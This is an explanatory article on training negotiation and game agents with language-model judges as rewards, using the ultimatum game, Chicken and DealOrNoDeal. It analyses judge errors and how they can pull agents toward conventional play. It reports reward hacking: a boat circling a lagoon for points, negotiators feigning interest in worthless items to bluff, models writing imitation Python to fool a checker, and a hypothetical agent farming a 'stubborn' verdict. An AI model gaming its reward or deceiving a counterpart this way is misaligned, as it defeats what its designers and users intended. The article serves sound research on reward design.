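# Training negotiation and game agents to play in a stated style with rewards from a language model

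## The three games and the idea of rewarding a style

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a large language model to decide much of what earns a high score. The user describes how the agent should behave, in a phrase or with a few examples, and the model classifies whether the agent's behaviour fits. The paper's opening example is a salary negotiation. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want an agent that bargains stubbornly, while a new hire who hopes for a good relationship with the company may want a versatile one. Both users want money, but they also want different styles of bargaining, so an agent that suits one will not suit the other, even if they face the same employer.

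In 2023, having an agent negotiate for you in a style you chose was a thought experiment. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long office marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed 69 employees about their goods, their prices and how they wanted to negotiate. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", another wanted to come across as nice because the trades were with coworkers, and another asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Salary negotiations may be next. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relayed a Financial Times report from October that Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without taking advantage of the other side, and that salaries were among the intended uses.

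The marketplace agents got their instructions from a persona prompt, a text that tells a language model what character to play. Kwon and colleagues instead built the user's wish into the score used to train the agent, so that the agent learns the style.

### Rewards, and what they stand in for

The agent is the program that learns. It acts in an environment, which for a negotiator consists of the items being negotiated over and the other player. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation (the state) and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. One complete run is an episode, which is a single offer and reply in the simplest game below and a full negotiation in the longest. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the training algorithm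 adjusts the network's weights after each batch of episodes to favour whatever earned more reward. Only the reward guides these adjustments, so if two ways of playing earn the same reward, training gives the agent no reason to prefer one.

Booth, Knox and colleagues describe experts as usually designing reward functions by ad hoc trial and error until they find one that works. For a bargaining agent, the obvious reward is the number of points it wins. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained negotiators on this reward in *Deal or No Deal?*, and some of the agents feigned interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" those items. Nobody had asked for this bluff, but the reward didn't rule it out because it depended only on how many points an agent won, not on how it won them.

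It is hard to write a formula that rewards a negotiator for being "versatile". The word could mean changing its offer every turn or only when the other side objects, and it may or may not allow a return to an earlier offer that has started to look good. Each reading gives a different formula, and a user who knows what she means may not have an answer ready. Even for "stubborn", where one could count repeated offers, somebody has to decide whether an agent still qualifies if it gives up one small item after nine refusals. The formula also needs weights, which means deciding how much salary stubbornness is worth if it puts the whole deal at risk. The other established approach is to train a classifier on episodes that people have labelled. Kwon and colleagues object that this takes a great deal of labelled data, and that the next user, with a different wish, has to start over.

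Rewarding a style also faces a formal obstacle, though it matters less here than one might expect. A standard reward depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of acceptable behaviour no such reward exists. One of its examples has two states with two actions each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Suppose a reward makes all three acceptable policies optimal. Then switching to the second action in either state alone loses no reward, so switching in both loses none either, and the forbidden policy is also optimal. A style such as "give way on the hats or on the books, but never on both" can have this structure.

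The example is no longer a problem if the designer lets acceptable policies differ slightly in score, as long as each beats the forbidden one. A designer can also include the conversation so far in the state, as Kwon and colleagues do for negotiation, so that the reward can depend on whether the agent has made the same offer before. The word for the style is still vague, and no theorem helps with that.

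Any reward formula only approximates what its designer wants, so training can raise the score without producing the intended behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never completed the course, but it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average.

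Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it as training that shifts behaviour towards whatever raises the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. They argue that every proxy is a lossy compression, in which quite different behaviours receive the same score. They also argue that replacing the formula with a language model does not remove the gap between the proxy and the true objective, because the reward then inherits that model's blind spots.

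### The rules of the three games

Kwon and colleagues tested their idea on games small enough that an experimenter can write down exactly what each user wants and check the result.

In the ultimatum game, one player, the Proposer, receives a sum of money and proposes how to split it with the other, the Responder. If the Responder accepts, both receive their shares; if the Responder rejects, both get nothing. For example, if the Proposer offers $40 out of $100 and the Responder accepts, the Proposer keeps $60 and the Responder gets $40. In experiments, Proposers typically offer around 40 percent, and Responders often reject offers below 30 percent, even though a Responder who cared only about money would accept $1. The learning agent plays the Responder and makes one decision per episode. Because rejecting always forfeits the amount offered, a rule about when to reject can't increase the Responder's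 earnings in that round. The rule expresses a preference about how to be treated, and the game lets researchers study that preference separately from the goal of earning more.

**Matrix games.** Two players each choose an action at the same time, without talking, and a table gives the payoffs. The game of Chicken is the usual story of two drivers heading straight for each other. In the version that Kwon and colleagues used, action 1 corresponds to swerving and action 2 to driving on:

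| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 drives on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. If player 1 drives on while player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both drive on, both get 0. The learning agent in these experiments picks one of the four cells, as if it controlled both drivers, so the user's request is about which outcome the game should have.

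**DealOrNoDeal.** Lewis and colleagues designed this negotiation task at Facebook and collected 5,808 human dialogues for it. Two players must divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each has a value for every kind of item and cannot see the other's values. The values are set so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and they cannot both score 10. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

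In the original version, the players typed ordinary English. Kwon and colleagues replaced this with five coded moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree, end) and allowed up to 100 steps. They call the learning agent Alice and train it against a fixed program called Bob.

In one of the negotiations, Alice and Bob divide one book, one hat and three balls. For Alice, the book is worth 0, the hat 7 and each ball 1. For Bob, the book is worth 3, the hat 7 and each ball 0. If Alice gets the hat and the balls and Bob gets the book, she scores 10 and he scores 3. If Bob gets the hat and the book and Alice gets the balls, he scores 10 and she scores 3. No agreement can give them equal scores, because whoever gets the hat scores at least 7 and the other scores at most 3.

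### Conventional play, and when an experiment can reveal a slide

From here on, *style* means the manner of play a user asks for, as distinct from winning or scoring well. A style may raise the score, lower it or, like the cowboy's drawl, have no obvious effect on it. The *judge* is the language model that evaluates whether an episode fits the style. The agent's reward is the judge's answer converted to a number.

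Such a judge is appealing because it brings a great deal of background knowledge to a short description. Kwon and colleagues credit language models with "commonsense priors about human behavior", and the boat story shows why these would be useful. One remedy Clark and Amodei suggested in 2016 was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, under which finishing the race would count because races normally work that way. They warned that such an inference could go wrong in a new setting.

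In the boat example, common sense agrees with what the designer wants, but the two can conflict. For example, a user might want her agent to reject any offer under 60 percent, which means turning down an even split. Much of what people have written about sharing money treats an even split as fair, so a language model judge trained on that writing may well mark the agent down for refusing one. It may also follow her instruction exactly. Finding out which it does would take an experiment, and the result could vary with the judge, the game or the wording.

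*Conventional play* means what most people would call fair, cooperative or sensible in a game, whatever the user asked for. This is a rough notion that varies between societies. Responders in some small-scale societies, for example, accept low offers that a Western student would refuse. A *slide* is a systematic error in which the reward or the agent moves from the stated style towards conventional play. The judge can cause a slide if its verdicts favour conventional play, but a slide can also occur when the verdicts are right and the agent still learns to play more conventionally than the user wanted. An experimenter can predict the direction of a slide and look for it, unlike the lagoon in CoastRunners, which nobody foresaw.

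An experiment can reveal a slide toward conventional play only if the stated style and conventional play call for different behaviour. In the ultimatum game, suppose that offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, that conventional play means rejecting anything below 30, and that the user asks for rejection below 60. The two standards differ only on offers from 30 up to 60. A judge that marked every episode by convention would therefore still agree with the user's rule on 70 offers out of 100. If the user had asked for a threshold of 30, the same judge would have scored 100 out of 100. A high average means little unless one knows how many of the test cases fell where the two standards differ.

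In Chicken, the judge's verdicts can show whether it is following the user's request or convention even when the agent's choice does not. If the user asks for equal payoffs, two cells qualify, 2–2 and the crash at 0–0, though most people would call only 2–2 sensible. An agent that settles on 2–2 has done what the user asked, but it would have done the same under a purely conventional judge. The evidence comes instead from the judge's verdict on the crash, because the crash fits the literal request but not convention. If the user asks for player 1 to come out ahead, only the 3–1 cell qualifies, so the agent's choice is informative too.

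A negotiation may also end before the players' styles become apparent. If Bob accepts Alice's opening proposal, a stubborn Alice and an accommodating one have behaved identically. They behave differently once Bob refuses, when a conventional bargainer would start to look for a compromise. The final score is also a poor guide to style, because with the book, the hat and the three balls, one player finishes at least four points ahead however politely they bargain.

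Even in the informative cases, a mistake doesn't prove that the judge is sliding toward convention. A judge that approves of accepting 58 percent under a 60 percent rule may just be imprecise with numbers. A second user who departs from convention in the other direction, such as one who wants to accept anything from 10 percent up, helps distinguish the two explanations. Imprecision should scatter errors around both thresholds, while a slide would make the judge approve of accepting an even split for the first user and of rejecting a 20 percent offer for the second.

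## How a description of a style becomes a reward

Kwon and colleagues turn a style into a reward by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about each episode. The prompt has four parts, ρ1 to ρ4. ρ1 describes the task, such as Alice and Bob negotiating how to split books, hats and balls. ρ2 specifies the style the user wants, with either a few labelled examples or a short description. ρ3 is the episode the agent has just played, written out as text, and ρ4 is the question, such as "Is Alice a stubborn negotiator?" The user supplies ρ2 once, before training starts. To get a different style, another user changes ρ2 and the name of the style in ρ4, without retraining the language model.

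Two small programs connect the language model to the training. A parser called f turns the states and actions of an episode into the text of ρ3. Another, called g, searches the model's answer for "Yes" or "No" and returns 1 or 0. The language-model reward for an episode is then

r = g(LLM(ρ1 + ρ2 + ρ3 + ρ4)),

where the plus signs join pieces of text. The full loop, for a negotiation, looks like this:

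```
write ρ1, ρ2 and ρ4
repeat for each training episode:
    Alice and Bob play one episode
    ρ3     = f(states and actions of the episode)
    answer = LLM(ρ1 + ρ2 + ρ3 + ρ4)
    if answer has neither "Yes" nor "No": skip the episode
    r      = g(answer)          # Yes -> 1, No -> 0
    adjust Alice's policy using r
```

In the paper's illustration, the user wants a versatile negotiator and gives one example. Alice asks for the book and the hat, Bob wants the hat, and Alice asks for the book and a ball instead. The example is labeled "Yes, because she suggested different proposals." The new episode opens the same way, but Alice repeats her first request and gets it, and both players score 5 points. The model outputs No, so the reward is 0. Most people would call a 5–5 deal a good result, so the reward here reflects the requested style rather than the usual idea of a good deal. This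 output is part of a diagram showing how the procedure should work, not a measured result.

Only the negotiation experiments run the full loop. Querying GPT-3 was expensive, so for the ultimatum game Kwon and colleagues generated 50 offers, collected the model's answers in a batch and used the saved answers as the reward. For the matrix games they left out ρ3. The prompt lists the game's four cells, and the model picks those that meet the user's objective, so a single answer determines the reward for every episode. The prompt also ends partway through a definition ("Total welfare is"), so the model has to finish defining the objective before it picks any cells.

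### The judge, the learners and the baselines

The judge was text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, run at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

For the one-step games, Kwon and colleagues used a DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to predict the reward of each available action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It trained for 10,000 steps in the ultimatum game and 500 in the matrix games. For negotiation they used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes the moves of an episode more likely if the episode received a high reward. The judge gives only one verdict per negotiation, so the verdict doesn't show which of Alice's moves led to it. Alice's network first learned to predict the next move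 in the human negotiations that Lewis and colleagues had collected, then trained on 250 negotiation contexts (sets of items and values) with the judge's reward.

To see what the judge contributes, one needs something to compare it with. Kwon and colleagues used three baselines.

One baseline is a supervised model, a small neural network trained on the same labelled examples that appear in the judge's prompt (either ten or one in the ultimatum game, and three in negotiation). Its input is numbers and coded moves, so it cannot use the written explanations that accompany some examples. It also has no background knowledge of bargaining that could bias its labels towards conventional play. If it labelled an unusual style more accurately than the judge did, that would hint that background knowledge was making the judge's labels worse.

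The no-objective prompt, used in the matrix games, leaves out the user's objective and asks which options the two players should select. It is the closest the paper comes to measuring directly what the judge treats as sensible play by default. If the judge slides from a stated objective toward that default, its verdicts should resemble its answers to this prompt. But GPT-3 often invented payoffs when given this prompt, and its answers were close to random, so we can learn little about convention from the comparison.

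The remaining baseline is an agent trained on the true reward, which comes from the *ground-truth rule*, the experimenters' exact written definition of the style. For example, the rule for the stubborn style is that Alice repeatedly suggests the same proposal. This agent is still limited by the weaknesses of the learner and the partner. In negotiation, it satisfied the rules 84 percent of the time on average, compared with 80 percent for agents trained by the judge, so most of the judge-trained agents' failures would have happened even with a perfect judge.

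The judge is not supposed to see the ground-truth rule. Kwon and colleagues write that they never state it explicitly in the ultimatum prompt, which is true of the version with ten unexplained examples. But the version with one explained example reveals the threshold. In it, the reason given for the Responder to reject is that "$0.22 < $3", and $3 out of $10 is exactly the rule's 30 percent. A judge with that prompt has to apply a threshold, which is easier than inferring one.

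### Two measures of accuracy

*Labelling accuracy* is the share of episodes on which the judge's reward, r, matches the reward under the ground-truth rule, r*. *Agent accuracy* is the share of episodes in which the trained agent satisfies the rule (r* = 1). Kwon and colleagues measure labelling accuracy during training and agent accuracy afterwards.

A reward model can label episodes accurately and still be useless for training an agent. For the versatile style, the supervised model was about as accurate as GPT-3 but trained a much worse agent. It answered No 96 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the agent's negotiations were not versatile, so a model that always answered No would have been right on 70 percent of them. But it would also have given every episode a reward of 0, leaving the agent nothing to learn from.

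The matrix games show the opposite pattern, with average labelling accuracy of 61 percent and agent accuracy of 88 percent. The scoring explains much of this gap, because Kwon and colleagues gave the judge's answer a score of 0 if it included any wrong cell, while an agent needs to find only one right cell to score full marks.

The judge's labelling accuracy also depends on which episodes it sees, and these change as training changes the agent's play. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models, cites a case where the share of wrong answers that a checking model caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model producing the answers grew stronger. Accuracy on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor predictor of the judge's accuracy in the later stages of training.

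### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge is right on 70 percent of episodes. Whether the agent learns the style depends on how the judge's errors are distributed.

Take one offer in the ultimatum game that the user wants to reject. A perfect judge gives 1 for rejecting it and 0 for accepting. Now let each verdict flip with probability e, independently every time. Rejecting earns 1 with probability 1 − e, and accepting earns 1 with probability e, so on average the right action is ahead by

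(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

With e = 0.1 the lead is 0.8, and with e = 0.4 it is 0.2. When e is below one half, the lead is positive, and a DQN, which estimates the average reward of each action, will learn to choose the right one given enough episodes. At one half the verdicts carry no information, and above one half the agent learns the opposite of what the user wanted.

Judges may also be wrong more often in one direction. If a judge rejects good episodes at rate FN and approves bad ones at rate FP, the gap between its approval rates for good and bad episodes is J = 1 − FN − FP, known as Youden's index. A small J slows learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) study a learner that knows the error rates and corrects its rewards for them, and their upper bound on the number of samples it needs grows with 1/J². Compared with an error-free judge, the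 bound is about 1.6 times as large when both error rates are 10%, and 25 times as large when both are 40%.

Most newer evidence comes from training language models on mathematics and code, where a program or another model marks each answer right or wrong. These tasks are very different from bargaining, but the reward has the same form, a 0 or 1 from a fallible checker. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive that random errors change only the speed of learning while J is positive, and that learning reverses when J is negative. They found the predicted boundary at J = 0 in experiments on Python programming. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40 percent of the questions flipped, against 75.9 percent with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30 percent flips, where J is still 0.4, so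 the theory overstates how much error some models can tolerate. Even when errors only slow learning, they lead to a worse agent if the amount of training is fixed.

Errors that depend on the episode have a different effect from random errors. The conventional judge from the earlier example, which applies a 30 percent threshold when the user wants 60 percent, is right on 70 percent of offers, as is a judge that flips three verdicts in ten at random. The table gives the average lead of the right action under each judge.

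| | Offers under 30 | Offers from 30 up to 60 | Offers of 60 and over | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, e = 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 70% | 100% |
| Judge applies a 30 percent threshold | +1 | −1 | +1 | 70% | 70% |

With random flips, the right action earns more reward on average for every offer, so an agent with enough training learns to respond correctly to all of them. With the conventional judge, the agent learns to accept every offer of 30 percent or more, and further training only reinforces this. Youden's index (J) doesn't distinguish the two judges either, since it is 0.4 for both if the agent tries both actions equally often.

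An agent that sees only rewards can't detect this problem. If the user's rule is 60 percent but the judge slides to 30 percent, the agent gets the same rewards as it would from a 30 percent rule judged faithfully. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. If the reward may be wrong in any way at all, every agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible play is at least half that of the worst agent. To do better, an agent needs outside information about where the reward can be trusted.

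*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), by Egashira, Vero and colleagues, tests deliberate errors of both kinds. They trained two language models on sums with decimals, which the models solved about 20 percent of the time at first and 90 percent after training with a perfect checker. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Consistently approving wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off too low. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write imitation Python code with an arbitrary number as its output.

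In one of their comparisons, some checkers approved answers that were merely close to correct. A checker that approved such answers on only one side of the correct answer led to worse results than one that approved them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker approved fewer wrong answers at the start. This finding is directly relevant to slides, which are one-sided by definition.

How far the damage from a judge's errors spreads depends on what the agent controls. The Responder in the ultimatum game does not choose the offers it receives, so a judge that is wrong about offers between 30 and 60 percent spoils the agent's play on those offers and can leave the rest intact. Alice, however, influences everything that happens in a negotiation. If a judge calls her stubborn whenever she uses the coded move "insist", the mistake might be rare early in training, but she could learn to insist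 once in every negotiation, change her offer straight afterwards and collect the reward each time.

Saving the judge's answers makes even random mistakes systematic. The argument about flips assumes that errors occur independently on each verdict, but in the ultimatum game the judge answered only once per offer. The learner reused those 50 answers for 10,000 steps, or about 200 times each if the offers came up equally often. A wrong answer was therefore repeated every time its offer came up, and restarting the learner with a new random seed doesn't correct it. The averages fit this account. Labelling accuracy was 91 percent and agent accuracy was 90 percent, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 100 percent. If new random errors had affected 9 percent of verdicts, the right action would still have led by 0.82, and the agent should have come close to 100 percent as well. However,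 the similarity between labelling and agent accuracy doesn't show the direction of the mistakes, so it can't by itself establish a slide.

In negotiation the transcripts vary, so identical prompts are rarer, but a judge that misreads some feature of a transcript will probably misread it again. Using several judges helps less than expected because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were about as useful as two independent ones. Occasional correct rewards can help more. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth training step largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing runs needed it on every second step. For a style, the closest thing to a perfect checker is the user reading some of the episodes.

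### Where conventional play can enter

Conventional play can enter the procedure at six points: the user's words, the text of the episode, the judge (the most obvious source), the learner, the partner and the metric.

The prompt text around a user's stated preference can already contain a convention about fairness. In the published ultimatum game prompt, the question defines a desirable outcome as one where the Responder "punishes P1's selfish behavior" (P1 is the Proposer). That definition suits a user who rejects offers under 30 percent. Kwon and colleagues used the same set of offers for a user who rejects offers under 60 percent, and one of them gives the Responder $5.79 out of $10. This user wants to reject it, but it is hard to call a Proposer selfish for keeping $4.21. If the question kept its wording for this user, the definition conflicted with her examples, and that wording could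 partly explain why a language model might wrongly approve of accepting the offer.

The parser f determines what the judge sees. The negotiation transcripts end with a line stating whether the players agreed and how many points each received. The ground-truth rule for stubbornness doesn't use points, so including them could lead the judge to score a negotiation by how fair or successful it was. The parser g can also hide a problem, because training and evaluation both leave out episodes where the judge gives no clear Yes or No. Kwon and colleagues say this was rare, but if a judge gave unclear answers mostly on unusual play, leaving out those episodes would remove the cases that could show it was scoring something other than the stated style.

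Language models used as judges differ in what they count as conventional. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found that four of the ten models they tested consistently made more generous offers than people. They tested the models as players, though, and a model that makes generous offers may not judge offers by the same standard.

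Even with a flawless judge, an agent can fail to learn the requested style. Alice starts as an imitation of human negotiators, and training changes that only if Alice sometimes produces the requested style by chance and earns a reward for it. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of language models, training likewise cannot amplify a kind of answer that the model never produces. A user who requests a strange enough style might therefore get an agent that bargains much like the people in the training data. Bob, whose network also comes from supervised learning, can keep a style from showing by agreeing early.

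A conventional agent can get a perfect score on the metric. This happens in Chicken when the user asks for equal payoffs and the agent always picks the 2–2 outcome.

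## Ultimatum game: rejecting offers by an unusual rule

In the ultimatum game the agent makes one decision per episode, so a style amounts to a list of the offers it should turn down. Kwon and colleagues wrote five ground-truth rules of this kind, each for a different imagined user:

- reject any offer below 30 percent of the pot
- reject any offer below 60 percent of the pot
- reject an unfair offer if it is below $10, and accept unfair offers otherwise
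- reject an unfair offer if it is below $100, and accept unfair offers otherwise
- reject everything except exactly 50 percent

They suggest that the 30 percent user might be a student and the 60 percent user someone wealthier, who presumably loses less by rejecting an offer. The table shows how the rules apply to three offers from a $100 pot.

| Rule | $25 offered | $55 offered | $65 offered |
|---|---|---|---|
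| Reject below 30 percent | reject | accept | accept |
| Reject below 60 percent | reject | reject | accept |
| Reject if unfair and below $10 | accept | accept | accept |
| Reject if unfair and below $100 | reject | depends on "unfair" | depends on "unfair" |
| Reject all but 50 percent | reject | reject | reject |

Kwon and colleagues don't define "unfair". If it means less than half, the $100 user accepts $55, but if it means any unequal split, she rejects it even though the inequality favours her. The dollar rules also depend on the size of the pot. The published prompt uses a $10 pot, where both dollar users would treat almost every offer alike, so their pots were presumably larger.

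Most people would accept $55 out of $100. The user who wants at least 60 percent rejects it as too little, and the user who accepts only exactly 50 percent rejects it as too much.

### Which rule is unusual

*Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives the percentage of Responders who rejected each offer in an experiment with farmers in Kenya and students in the United States.

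| Share offered | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan farmers rejecting | 100 | 100 | 90 | 48 | 4 | 0 |
| US students rejecting | 100 | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

The two groups responded very differently to low offers, but nobody in either group rejected an even split. Rejecting offers below 30 percent is therefore an ordinary rule, whereas a 60 percent cut-off is unusual because it requires rejecting an even split.

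Responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half the money. CORE Econ suggests that they disliked a very unequal outcome even in their own favour, or didn't want the social debt that comes with a large gift. Those motives ought to grow stronger as the offer grows, but the 60 percent user refuses $55 and accepts $65.

A formula from economics makes the difference exact. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who want money but also dislike unequal outcomes. For two players it is

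U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0),

where x is the person's own money and y is the other player's. The number α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. With a β of 1, a person would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they consider very implausible.

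Let the pot be 1 and the Responder's share be s, so that the Proposer keeps 1 − s. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of 0. When s is below one half, the Responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting gives her

U = s − α(1 − 2s).

This is at least 0 when s ≥ α/(1 + 2α), so that fraction is her cut-off. If α is 0, she accepts anything. An α of 1/3 gives a cut-off of 20 percent, 0.75 gives 30 percent, 2 gives 40 percent and 12 gives 48 percent. The cut-off never reaches 50 percent, because the denominator is always more than twice the numerator.

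The 30 percent user therefore fits the theory, with α = 0.75. For the 60 percent user, solving the equation gives α = −3, which would describe someone who enjoys having less than the other player. Such a person would accept every offer below half, but this user wants to reject them.

Above one half the Responder is ahead by 2s − 1, and accepting gives her

U = s − β(2s − 1).

The responder would need a β above 5.5 to refuse 55 percent, far outside the limit that Fehr and Schmidt set. Dropping the limit doesn't help, because anyone with a β that high would also refuse 65 percent.

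Inequity aversion cannot produce the 60 percent user's rule, whatever the values of α and β. In an even split, neither player is ahead, so both penalties are zero and accepting is worth one half, compared with 0 for rejecting. Anyone the formula describes would therefore accept an even split, but the 60 percent user rejects it.

Her wish can still be reasonable. Fehr and Schmidt note that people judge fairness against a reference outcome, and they choose equality as that reference because laboratory subjects arrive as strangers with equal standing. A user who did most of the work that earned the money might use a different reference and find an offer of half insulting. A judge that assumes equality would then apply the wrong standard to her case.

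The exactly-50 rule is an extreme form of inequity aversion. With α and β both at 25, a Responder accepts only offers between about 49 and 51 percent, but a β of 25 is again far beyond the usual limit. No single α fits the dollar rules, because the formula's cut-off is a share of the pot. Refusing offers below $10 means a cut-off of 10 percent in a $100 pot and 40 percent in a $25 pot, each of which is ordinary on its own.

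### What the judge and the agents scored

Kwon and colleagues drew the ten splits in the prompt at random, and the prompts for the two percentage users differed only in their labels. For example, rejecting $5.79 out of $10 is labeled No for the 30 percent user but must be labeled Yes under the 60 percent rule.

The judge averaged 0.91 for labelling and 0.90 for the trained agents, while the supervised model averaged 0.67 on both. The gap comes from the prompts with a single example, because the two did about equally well with ten. With a single example, only the judge could read the explanation that stated the threshold, so the comparison mostly measures the value of the explanation. Kwon and colleagues also helped the supervised model somewhat by keeping the version that scored best on the 50 test offers.

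The judge's tie with the supervised model at ten examples is mild evidence that it doesn't wrongly favour an even split, since a judge with a strong bias that way should have done worse than the supervised model on the 60 percent user. But "about equally well" could still mean a difference of several points.

**The exactly-50 rule.** The judge and the supervised model scored perfectly on this rule, as did the agents they trained. Kwon and colleagues call the result trivial, probably because the offers included few or no even splits. A random offer from a $10 pot, rounded to the cent, is exactly $5.00 about once in a thousand draws. Without even splits, the rule is to reject every offer, which a small network can learn from very little data.

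The perfect score is still evidence that the reward followed the style. If the offers covered the whole range evenly, about half of them were for more than half the pot. A conventional judge would have favored accepting those offers and so would have scored around 50 percent. GPT-3 instead rewarded the Responder for rejecting them, as this user wished. The task was easy, though, if every example in the prompt had the same label.

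When Kwon and colleagues kept the single example but removed its explanation, labelling accuracy fell by about 32 points and agent accuracy by about 29. Some loss was probably unavoidable. In the published example, the Responder rejects $0.22 out of $10, which both percentage users approve of, as would anyone with a cut-off above 2.2 percent. If both users' prompts contained this example, the prompts were identical without the explanation, and a judge at temperature 0 should have given both users the same answers.

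Such a judge can't always be right for both users, because they disagree about 30 in every 100 evenly spread offers. Each answer on those offers is right for only one user, so the judge's average accuracy over the two can't exceed 85 percent. With any cut-off from 30 to 60 percent, including an even split, it would average exactly 85. If accuracy started near 90 percent, it fell 32 points to around 60. A default idea of fairness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, unless accuracy was much lower on the dollar rules than on the percentage rules. The explained prompt also included an instruction to think step by step. If that was removed too, the judge may have become worse at comparing numbers.

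Kwon and colleagues also tried leaving out the task description, ρ1, which names the ultimatum game and gives its rules. If the game's name biased the judge towards how people usually play, removing it should have helped users with unusual rules. Labelling accuracy rose by about 8 points with one explained example but fell by 4.4 with ten unexplained examples. On 50 offers, these changes are roughly four and two verdicts, and Kwon and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

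No score is available for the 60 percent rule on its own, which would be the most useful number here. The paper shows the results for the percentage and dollar rules as bar charts but doesn't print numbers for the individual rules. The README for the code Kwon and colleagues released describes the prompts and training programs but lists no scores.

### A slide that scores 90 percent

Suppose the user wants the agent to reject offers below 60 percent, but the judge applies a cut-off of 50 percent. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two disagree only on offers from 50 up to 60 percent. These make up a tenth of the total, so the judge's labelling accuracy is 90 percent.

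However long it trains, the agent ends up following the judge's rule, as in the earlier example of a judge with a 30 percent cut-off. It plays the fair rule perfectly and learns nothing about what made this user's request unusual, yet its accuracy under the user's rule is also 90 percent.

The very close match between these figures and the reported averages of 0.91 and 0.90 isn't evidence of a slide, because those averages cover several users and a judge could reach 0.91 in many ways. For instance, ten random examples don't fix a cut-off exactly. A learner with no ideas about fairness that put its cut-off halfway between the nearest examples on either side would typically miss the true one by about five points and score around 95 percent.

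The averages don't rule out a slide either. If the five rules count equally and the judge was perfect on the other four, a slide from 60 to 50 percent would lower the overall average only to 0.98, and a slide from 60 to 30 percent would lower it only to 0.94. An average of 0.91 is low enough to allow either slide as well as errors on other rules. If the judge was perfect on the other four, its accuracy on the 60 percent rule could have been as low as 0.55.

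Kwon and colleagues report a spread of ±0.27 beside the 0.91, but it doesn't settle the question because they don't say what it measures. If it is the standard deviation of single verdicts, each right or wrong, it is about as large as expected. If it is the standard deviation of average scores for separate rules or prompts, at least one score must have been below about 0.2. That would be a much worse failure than a slide to an even split, where the 60 percent user loses only ten points.

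The prompts give some reason to doubt that the judge shifted all the way to a 50 percent cut-off. The ten-example prompt for the 60 percent user included an offer of $5.79 labelled as one to reject, so a judge with a 50 percent cut-off would have had to contradict that example. If the single-example prompt explained this user's threshold in the same way as the published prompt, it contained a comparison with $6 that the judge only had to apply.

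An even split is a plausible default for a language model. LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, found that Llama3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reject any offer below 50 percent when they play the Responder themselves. The question's wording about selfish behaviour would also push a judge towards an even split.

The 50 saved verdicts for the 60 percent user could probably show whether the judge used a 50 percent cut-off instead. About five of the test offers should fall between 50 and 60 percent, and a judge using the lower cut-off would get only those five wrong. If five errors fell at random among the 50 offers, the chance of their landing on exactly those five would be about one in two million. A judge that was merely imprecise about numbers would also make mistakes just above 60 percent. A new experiment could test this better by drawing all its offers from between 50 and 60 percent,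 where a judge applying the user's rule would score 100 percent and a judge with a 50 percent cut-off would score 0.

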